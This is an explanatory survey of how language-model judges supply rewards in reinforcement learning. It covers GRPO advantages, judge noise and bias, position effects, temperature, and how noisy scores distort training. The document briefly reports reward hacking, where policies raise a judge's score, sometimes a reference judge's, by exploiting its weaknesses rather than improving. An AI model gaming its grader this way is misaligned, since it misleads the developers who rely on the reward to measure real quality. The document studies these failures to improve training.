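# Instability, collapse and reward hacking when language models judge reinforcement learning

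## How a language model's judgment becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the action, and changes so that highly rated actions become more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it after the model has learned to continue text and answer questions. For years the reward came mostly from a model fitted to human preferences, or from a program that compared the answer with a known solution. Now a second language model often grades the answer, and the grade is the reward. Such a grader can give the same answer different scores, give every answer the same score, or overrate certain kinds of answers. Training can then stall, fluctuate, collapse, or steer the model away from answers that are actually good.

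### Policy, reward and update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat that turns a heater on or off to keep a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability at each temperature. At first the policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. The training algorithm then makes rewarded actions more probable, in a step called a policy update. After many updates, the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and keeps it off when the room is warm.

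With a language model, the policy is the model itself. The prompt takes the place of the temperature, and a whole response counts as one action. The model writes that response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probabilities of the tokens multiply to give the probability of the response. The reward usually arrives once, at the end, with no indication of which sentence earned it. Lambert gives the general shape of the update, which for a whole response is:

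$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\theta$ its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The term with the gradient sign $\nabla$ is the direction in which to move those numbers to make $y$ more probable. $\Psi$ is a single number for how good the response was. The step makes $y$ more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A judge affects training, including through its errors, only by changing $\Psi$.

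### What a rule can check

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often supply the reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes two such checks. For some maths problems, the policy must put its final answer in a box so that a rule can find and verify it. For programming exercises, a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because they are hard for a policy to manipulate.

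Rules make mistakes too, mostly by rejecting correct answers that take an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of answer-checkers in mathematics, found that these false rejections become a bigger problem as the policy gets stronger. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that the choice between a rule-based checker and a model that checks answers made little difference to training when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, showed the same pattern in a policy of 1.7 billion parameters. Trained on problems that a symbolic checker can settle, the policy averaged 39.6% on five maths benchmarks with the checker as its reward and 40.9% with a language model as its judge. Trained on problems the checker cannot settle, it averaged 35.7% and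 43.2%.

Essays and advice are harder to check with a program. A request for help with a difficult letter has many good answers and no reference solution to compare them with. Instruction following falls in between, because a program can check only part of it. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer must be three bullets, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A program can count bullets and search for words, but real prompts usually ask a substantive question as well, and a word search can't determine whether the bullets answer it. Developers use judges in these cases, which may give one verdict on the whole response or assess it against several separate criteria.

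Large training runs mix these sources. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward system that covers more than 20 tasks. It combines rules, a 72-billion-parameter language model that scores responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on preference data for open-ended requests.

### Scalar reward models and generative judges

That last component, a scalar reward model, is a language model with its output replaced. As Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes it, an added "value head" produces a single number where the original model would have produced text. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the quantity to minimise is:

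$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below. Training therefore raises the score of the response the human chose relative to the other. The resulting score has no natural unit and comes without an explanation.

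A generative judge receives instructions, the prompt and the response, then writes its assessment as ordinary text, ending with a score or verdict that a program can extract. Developers can change what it rewards by rewriting the instructions. Many generative judges write their reasoning or a critique before giving the score or verdict. In the method of Whitehouse and colleagues, as in most of this work, only the score is used to train the policy, so two critiques that end in the same score have the same effect, even if one is better reasoned.

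Researchers disagree about whether scalar models or judges that reason in writing make the better reward. Whitehouse and colleagues argue that scalar models are prone to exploitation because they score without reasoning, and their reasoning judge did produce better policies than a scalar model. On the hard-to-check maths problems, with no reference answers available, the policy trained with the judge reached 43.4%, against 36.0% with the scalar model. On a creative-writing benchmark, the win rates were 14.7% and 8.5%. But the gains cannot all be attributed to written reasoning, because the judge had 32 billion parameters and the scalar model 8 billion, and for the maths runs the judge had also trained on responses from the policy it would grade. For maths checking, *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends verifiers that classify an answer directly over verifiers that write, because the direct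 classifiers proved much harder to exploit. Lambert adds that generative judges tend to trail scalar models on the standard tests of reward models.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models for hard-to-check tasks with a generative judge that works from written criteria. The judge and the policy are the same network, and DeepSeek trains it in both roles.

### What the judge reads and returns

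In the simplest format, the judge scores one response on its own. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used this format as a baseline. The judge gave a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescaled to between 0 and 1. In a second baseline, the judge compared the response with a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used whole-number scores from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might print, so they used the average of the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities, as the reward. If a judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4. Two responses that would both get a printed score of 7 can therefore receive different rewards.

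Judges can also compare two responses and say which is better. Training needs a number for each response, so Whitehouse and colleagues average a response's scores over all the comparisons it appears in. They also run each comparison in both orders, since judges tend to favour a response for its position. The price is a great many more judgments:

| Format | What the judge reads besides the prompt | Judgments for a group of eight |
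|---|---|---|
| Single response | one response | 8 |
| Single response with reference | one response and a reference answer | 8 |
| Every pair, both orders | two responses | 56 |
| All against one randomly chosen response, both orders | two responses | 14 |

Comparisons can also include a reference answer, and every format works with or without a written critique. Liu and colleagues mainly scored responses one at a time to save computation. Even so, the judges that reasoned before scoring needed four machines with eight graphics processors each, as many as the policy's training, and a run of 1,200 updates took about 120 hours.

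### From scores to an update

Most of the experiments on judges turn scores into model updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, which together form a rollout group. DeepSeekMath used 64; Liu and colleagues used 8.
2. The judge, or a rule, gives each response a reward $r_i$.
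3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each $r_i$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. This gives the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

5. The advantage takes the place of $\Psi$ for every token of the response. Responses above the group's average become more probable and responses below it less probable.

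Suppose the prompt asks how to request a pay rise, and the judge scores four responses on a scale from 0 to 9. The mean score is 6, and the squared differences from it add up to 10. Dividing by three (one less than the number of responses, as is usual for a sample) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.83.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect on its probability |
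|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +1 | +0.55 | raised |
| B | 5 | −1 | −0.55 | lowered |
| C | 4 | −2 | −1.10 | lowered |
| D | 8 | +2 | +1.10 | raised, twice as hard as A |

All four scores are positive, so without subtracting the mean, the update would make even response C more likely. Subtracting the mean also makes a uniformly generous judge harmless, because adding a point to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. The same calculation works for rule-based rewards. Yamani's *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath* gives an example with two right answers and two wrong ones. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.577, and the advantages are about +0.87 for the right answers and −0.87 for the wrong ones.

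GRPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. It divides each token's new probability by its old one and gives no credit for further change once that ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Some users leave out the division in step 4, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source implementation, has a setting for that.

The original algorithm also includes a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the objective. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model before this training. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference copy. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04. Hugging Face now sets it to zero by default, and Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it brought no improvement.

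### Checking one judge with another

A rising reward shows that the policy is getting better at earning high scores from the judge. To tell whether the responses are also improving, researchers need a separate measurement that isn't used in the updates. Human ratings are the natural choice, but collecting them at every stage of every run is too expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way round this at OpenAI. They let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human opinion and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and from these labels they trained much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the small models and tracked the gold score as well. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the policy went on optimising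 the small model's score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty's). On this curve the gold score peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the entire gain has gone. A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in their runs: its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early.

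The design is still in use with larger models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Liu and colleagues applied the design to generative judges. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to score about 164,000 training examples, then trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. These smaller judges supplied the rewards for training three policies, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results on 1,000 held-out prompts.

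The small model in such an experiment is the training judge, and the large one is the reference judge, which many papers call the gold judge. Because the training judge was trained on the reference judge's scores, a gap that opens between them points to error in the training judge rather than a difference in standards. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that a run went well, because some policies in Liu and colleagues' study also earned high scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, by exploiting its weaknesses.

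### Four kinds of failure

Experiments of this kind, together with repeated scoring of unchanged responses, bring out four separate failures:

- Inconsistent scores: the judge gives one unchanged response different scores on different readings, a variation known as judge noise.
- Lost contrast: the judge scores the responses in a group so nearly alike that their advantages say little or nothing about which is better.
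- Collapse or oscillation: the policy falls lastingly into degenerate or much worse output during training, or its reward or quality repeatedly rises and falls within one run.
- Reward hacking: the training judge's score rises without a matching rise in real quality.

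## Why a judge scores the same answer differently

Two scores for the same answer can differ because one judge is inconsistent or because two judges apply different standards. A single pair of scores isn't enough to tell which of these happened or which score is right.

### Noise, bias and disagreement

Suppose two judges each score the same essay ten times on a scale from 0 to 10, with the same prompt and settings each time. Experienced examiners have agreed that the essay deserves an 8.

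| | Ten scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7, 6, 7, 8, 7, 7, 6, 8, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
| Judge B | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.47 |

Judge B is the more consistent of the two and also the further from the examiners' mark. Splitting each score into three parts makes the difference exact:

$$s_{J,k}(y) = q(y) + b_J(y) + \varepsilon_{J,k}(y)$$

Here $s_{J,k}(y)$ is the score that judge $J$ gives response $y$ on reading $k$, and $q(y)$ is the response's quality on the same scale. $b_J(y)$ is the error the judge repeats on every reading, and $\varepsilon_{J,k}(y)$ is the random error, which averages to zero over many readings. Judge noise is the spread of $\varepsilon$, about 0.67 for A and 0.47 for B.

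The repeated error is about −1 for A and −3 for B. It is a judge bias if it depends on the kind of response. For example, B is biased against short essays if it takes three points off them and none off long ones. If B took three points off every response, the penalty would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

Disagreement between the judges is $b_A - b_B$, here two points. The essay's quality cancels out of that difference, so researchers can measure disagreement, like noise, without knowing what mark the essay deserves. To measure bias, they need either an outside standard, such as the examiners' mark, or a change that they know doesn't affect quality, such as reversing the order of two answers.

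### How often verdicts change

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, fifty times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict on that question. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because the instability was concentrated in some of the questions. Each judge went against its majority more than 20% of the time on eight questions, and never on eight or ten others, depending on the judge.

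The test was hard because Yagubyan picked answers of nearly equal quality. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so some flips reflect position rather than chance. When the same judges scored each answer alone on a ten-point scale, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. The average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single score for each answer is weak evidence of which is better.

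In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) kept the order fixed and set the temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a reference answer on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and repeated every comparison ten times. The table shows the chance that two runs disagreed and each judge's average score on MT-Bench, a benchmark where judges score single answers from 1 to 10.

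| Judge | Two runs disagree, Arena-Hard | Average score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 7.64 |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's. If nine verdicts out of ten agree, Yagubyan's measure gives 10%, and Ayyagari's gives 20% because nine of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree.

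The noise again came from a minority of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the comparisons, and in those cases two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The changes mostly averaged out over a whole benchmark, and no model's overall win or loss against the reference answers reversed.

Some judges used for training are steadier than this. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge applied a checklist to ten fixed solutions, ten times each, and its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. Ten solutions are a small sample, and a narrow yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for variation than an overall mark.

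### Sampling and arithmetic

A judge writes by drawing each token at random according to its probability. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is, by turning each probability $p_i$ into

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a judge has a 60% chance of giving a 7 and a 40% chance of giving an 8 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a 7 to 69%. At a temperature of 0, the judge always picks the more likely token, which is 7. A judge that writes a critique first samples many more tokens before it reaches the score, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different assessment.

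*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested how temperature affects a judge that scores sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with its user. The judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of its repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between its average scores and the true level of sycophancy was about 0.88 at all three temperatures, but the responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels.

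*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that temperature had little effect on DeepSeek-V3.2's average error when it marked physics questions without seeing a solution. The average fractional error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Individual marks could still have changed without moving the average, so this is better evidence about accuracy than about random variation in the marks.

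Temperature zero removes the deliberate randomness but not all variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a result. A provider's server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. The difference usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their ranking. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that the rest of the response may then differ too.

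*GYROval* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open-weight model, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. With software that does the arithmetic the same way regardless of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software reduces the server's throughput by roughly a third, and hosted services don't currently guarantee reproducible outputs.

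In Yagubyan's experiment, setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari suspects that batching and rounding cause the flips that remain at temperature zero, but did not test this.

### The order and wording of the prompt

Judges that compare two answers often favour one because of its position. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 comparisons built to mislead judges. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, changed 32% of its verdicts, while MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, changed 14.7%.

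A judge that consistently prefers the answer in one position is biased. If the training code shuffles the order of the answers on every call, this bias shows up as noise in the scores, because which answer gets the favoured position varies from call to call.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. Pair instability is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts contradict each other. The number of ordering violations is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking.

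In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different strength. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are more like a rollout group, whose responses also come from a single model.

| | Pair instability, easy | Pair instability, hard | Ordering violations, easy | Ordering violations, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
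| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 judges, but it still gave contradictory verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs. Pair instability includes random variation as well as position bias, because the judges ran at their default temperatures. The human figures also include disagreement between people, because a different person judged each order.

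Most of Gemini's ordering violations come from the reversals. Each contradictory pair forces at least one change, so if a quarter of the 15 pairs are contradictory, they account for 3.75 of the 4.1 violations. Circular preferences, in which a judge prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, add little.

Rewording the instructions can change the verdict too. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes could be chance, since each majority came from only 20 trials and the verdicts on some questions were split almost evenly. Feng and colleagues found that rewording had little effect on their two measures for Qwen3-4B, although overall rates can stay level while individual verdicts change.

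### Scales that leave the levels undefined

A prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 10 often doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, so the judge has to decide it anew on every call. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings of each response and found that at least one in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating. The ratings also clustered at the high end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a strictly higher rating to the answer GPT-4 had chosen as better in only 50.1% of pairs.

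Rating scales with fewer levels may make scores more reliable. *PersistBench* (2026) compared scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples, and its three judges agreed most on the 5-point scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that scores from 0 to 5 matched human scores best. But *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found ratings from 0 to 10 more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. That comparison is not exact because it used an adapted measure of agreement for the ratings.

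Settling the criteria in advance also seems to help. Feng and colleagues had judges write down their criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. Pair instability fell by 16.1% and ordering violations by 11.0%, so most of the inconsistency remained, but the drop suggests that the judges had been changing their standards from one pair to the next.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the criteria without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not more with humans.

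### Critiques that don't match the verdict

A judge may list serious faults and then pass the response, or praise it and then fail it. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues showed another model, gpt-oss-120b, the response, criterion, critique and verdict, and asked whether the critique supported the verdict. In seven of eight settings, the critique and verdict matched more often when the judge gave its verdict first.

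That doesn't mean the reasoning was better, since a critique written after the verdict can simply justify a decision already made. Verdicts were most repeatable when the judge wrote no critique, as one would expect if critiques add variation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can also mislead a weaker judge into the wrong verdict. In their training experiments, the verdict-first format produced the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many margins were smaller than the variation between runs.

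### When the judges disagree

Changing the judge can change a score far more than repeating the call to the same judge. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on a scale from 0 to 1 in *MÖVE*, a German benchmark of language models for public administration. To test repeated calls, they had GPT-4o Mini score 200 outputs per task ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. To compare judges, they had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each score 200 outputs per measure.

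| Measure | Standard deviation within one judge | Standard deviation between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the source text | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant material | 0.054 | 0.221 |

Disagreement between judges was thus two to four times the variation within one judge. Dalerci and colleagues call this a ratio of variances, but the figures are standard deviations. Squaring them gives a variance ratio of about 5 to 17. The researchers measured noise only for GPT-4o Mini, and the other two judges could be noisier.

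The three judges' rankings of the outputs matched only moderately, with average correlations between 0.43 and 0.68. A difference in strictness alone would have left the rankings the same, so the judges also differed in other ways. When scoring faithfulness, GPT-4o Mini marked an answer down unless the source stated the causal link outright, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference, so they would reward different answers if used as judges in training.

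Close agreement between judges doesn't prove accuracy either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Everyone agreed closely where the official marking rules were clear, but the rules did not cover answers that reached the correct conclusion and left out a decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently reproduced the stricter reading, which the rules also allowed.

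### What repetition and temperature zero can't fix

Scoring the essay another hundred times would give a better estimate of judge B's noise, but B's average would stay near 5, and nothing in the scores would show that the examiners gave it an 8. Yang, Hou and Yang found the same when Qwen3-1.7B voted repeatedly on LLMBar. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges, so extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes. Averaging does reduce the random part of a score, and some training methods use it for that.

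Setting the temperature to zero hides the uncertainty in a judge's scores. A response with a 60% chance of a 7 and another with a 95% chance both get a 7 every time. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may reduce variance only by introducing bias.

### How newer judges compare

Many of these measurements used models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model isn't always a more consistent judge. In Ayyagari's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed fewer verdicts on Arena-Hard than Sonnet 4.5. But on the opening questions of MT-Bench, two runs of Sonnet 4.6 disagreed about which of two models scored higher 14.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Sonnet 4.5.

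Newer judges can agree closely with one another. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement on the Thai bar exam answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 0.77, while the three examiners reached 0.36. The whole gap came from the one question that the marking rules did not cover, and both groups reached 0.75 on the other two. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.8 also ranked 800 training outputs largely alike, though the pairwise comparison excluded every pair that either judge had tied.

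A newer version of a model can also be a much worse judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of machine learning proposals. The new version wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still at least 42% below that of the old version. On a set of code reviews, the new version easily distinguished good work from bad.

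Stronger models than these have since appeared, and they may be less noisy as judges. But a training run needs many judgments, so experimenters often use small open models to keep the cost down. Zhang and colleagues trained with judges of 3 and 20 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues with judges of 1.7 to 14 billion. Measurements on older and smaller models are therefore still relevant to many training experiments.

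## What noisy or tied scores do to training

GRPO first subtracts the group's mean score, which removes any error that all the responses share. But it then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn small random errors into full-size updates.

### Small errors, full-size advantages

Suppose a judge scores eight responses to each of two prompts. The responses to the first prompt differ in quality, and their scores range from 2 to 8. The responses to the second all deserve a 7, and their scores differ only because of judge noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about what Yagubyan measured for two small OpenAI models on a ten-point scale.

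| Response | Score where quality differs | Score where quality is equal | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.9 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.3 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.1 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 7.6 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 5 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.7 | −0.5 |

The standard deviations are 2 and 0.6. Dividing by them gives the two groups identical advantages, because the second column repeats the pattern of the first on a smaller scale. Groups of eight with different patterns would still have the same total weight, because the squared advantages in each add up to seven unless all eight scores are equal. Without the division, the largest advantage would be 3 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, so noise would still move the policy, but less than a third as strongly.

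Groups of nearly equal responses are probably common, since the same policy writes every response in a group. Feng and colleagues found that the judges they tested were least consistent on answers from a single model.

### How often an advantage has the wrong sign

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, worked out how often an advantage keeps the correct sign when the scores are noisy. They treat each score as the response's true reward plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$. If the true reward lies a distance $|\Delta|$ from the group's true mean, and the group has $G$ responses, then

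$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The square root appears because a response's own error is part of the group's mean, so subtracting the mean removes a little of that error. Dividing by the standard deviation can't change a sign, so the formula holds with or without that step.

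For a group of eight whose true rewards have a standard deviation of one point, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Response 1 point from the mean | Response 0.25 points from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 98% | 70% |
| 1 point | 86% | 61% |

With one point of noise in the scores, training makes a slightly better-than-average response less likely about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss.

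The formula assumes the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large for every response. Zheng and colleagues regard it as a best case, since real judges also make systematic errors that depend on a response's position or length. They add that errors are correlated among responses to the same prompt, which they expect to make the problem worse. But an error shared by all eight responses cancels out, so correlation does harm only when it affects some responses and not others.

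### Where the errors come from

Zheng and colleagues studied judges that score a travel plan for a group of people. Such a judge has to estimate how satisfied each traveller would be, and also decide how much each traveller counts. With $u_i$ for the true satisfaction of traveller $i$ and $w_i$ for the intended weight, they split the variance of the score into four parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat R) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_{\delta_i}^2 + \text{Var}\Big(\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Big) + \sigma_\epsilon^2 + \sum_i \sigma_{\eta_i}^2\sigma_{\delta_i}^2$$

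Here $\delta_i$ is the error in the judge's estimate of traveller $i$'s satisfaction, $\eta_i$ is the drift in that traveller's weight from one judgment to the next, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. The last term comes from multiplying the satisfaction errors by the drift. The decomposition assumes that all the errors average to zero, that the three types are independent, and that errors about different travellers' satisfaction are also independent.

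The weights always add up to one, so drift in the weights has no effect when all the travellers are equally satisfied, but it matters when their interests conflict. In one case, a judge rated the satisfaction of five travellers at 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. No weight moved by more than about 0.07 from its average, but the changes gave more weight to the two least satisfied travellers and lowered the plan's score by 0.69 points. Across the experiment, drift explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in the scores, so most of the instability had other causes.

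To measure that instability, the researchers rewrote each of 60 plans in 55 ways that changed the wording, order or layout but not the content. At temperature zero, Gemini 3 Flash always gave identical texts identical scores. But when the researchers changed only the order in which a plan discussed its three travellers, the plan's score moved from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for five orderings of the same plan ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

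If a judge always gives identical texts the same score, this kind of error is strictly a bias, and averaging repeated scores would not remove it. But it can still scatter the scores within a rollout group much as noise does, because the policy words and arranges each response differently.

### When noise only slows training

Random errors that average to zero need not change what the policy learns in the end. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise condition for this, though the noise it studies comes from the training data instead of a judge. Its policies recommend films, books or music in response to requests on Reddit. The existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one person's reply at random and rewards the policy for naming the same titles. A good list can therefore score well against one reply and earn no reward against another. On the film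 data, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

Averaging the reward over all the replies removes this noise. Li and colleagues prove that it also leaves the expected update unchanged, as long as the number dividing the rewards does not depend on the group's own rewards. The same reasoning applies to independent judge noise. When the divisor meets that condition, random errors make the updates more erratic, so training needs more updates to make the same progress.

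The experiments mostly fit that account. When the researchers averaged out the choice of reply inside Rank-GRPO, a 2-billion-parameter policy found 0.93 percentage points more of the recommended titles after 2,000 updates. Their preferred method, which rewards a title if anyone named it, reached Rank-GRPO's 2,000-update score with 25% to 53% as many updates. The final difference was smaller. When 9-billion-parameter policies were trained until neither method improved, the gap was 0.08 points, well within the margin of error, although Rank-GRPO used 117 GPU-hours and the preferred method used 48. With 4 billion parameters, a gap of 0.83 points remained. The preferred method also changes how often each request appears in training, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

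### When noise does lasting harm

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's own rewards, which breaks the condition in that proof. Noise increases this standard deviation, so real differences in quality count for less. If noise contributes as much variance as quality does, the standard deviation rises by about 40%, and the part of each advantage that reflects quality shrinks to roughly 70% of what it would be without noise.

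Errors that usually go in one direction cause a worse problem. For example, seven responses might always score 7, while an eighth of the same quality scores 7.5 nine times in ten and 2.5 once in ten. The eighth response's average score is also 7, so its average advantage would be zero if advantages were not divided by the group's standard deviation. With the division, only the error's direction matters, not its size. The response's advantage is +2.47 after the small overestimate and −2.47 after the large underestimate, which averages to +1.98. Training would make this response much more likely although it is no better than the others. Real differences among the other seven would weaken the effect, and errors symmetric around zero would cancel.

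Li and colleagues ran into a related problem when they averaged rewards. If 40 people replied to a request and one of them named a title, that title gets a reward of 1/40. If the other seven lists in the group get a reward of 0 at that position, the title's advantage is about +2.47, the same as if all 40 people had named it. Rewards of 0 or 1 don't have this problem. In a group of eight with at least one of each, the standard deviation is between 0.35 and 0.53, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

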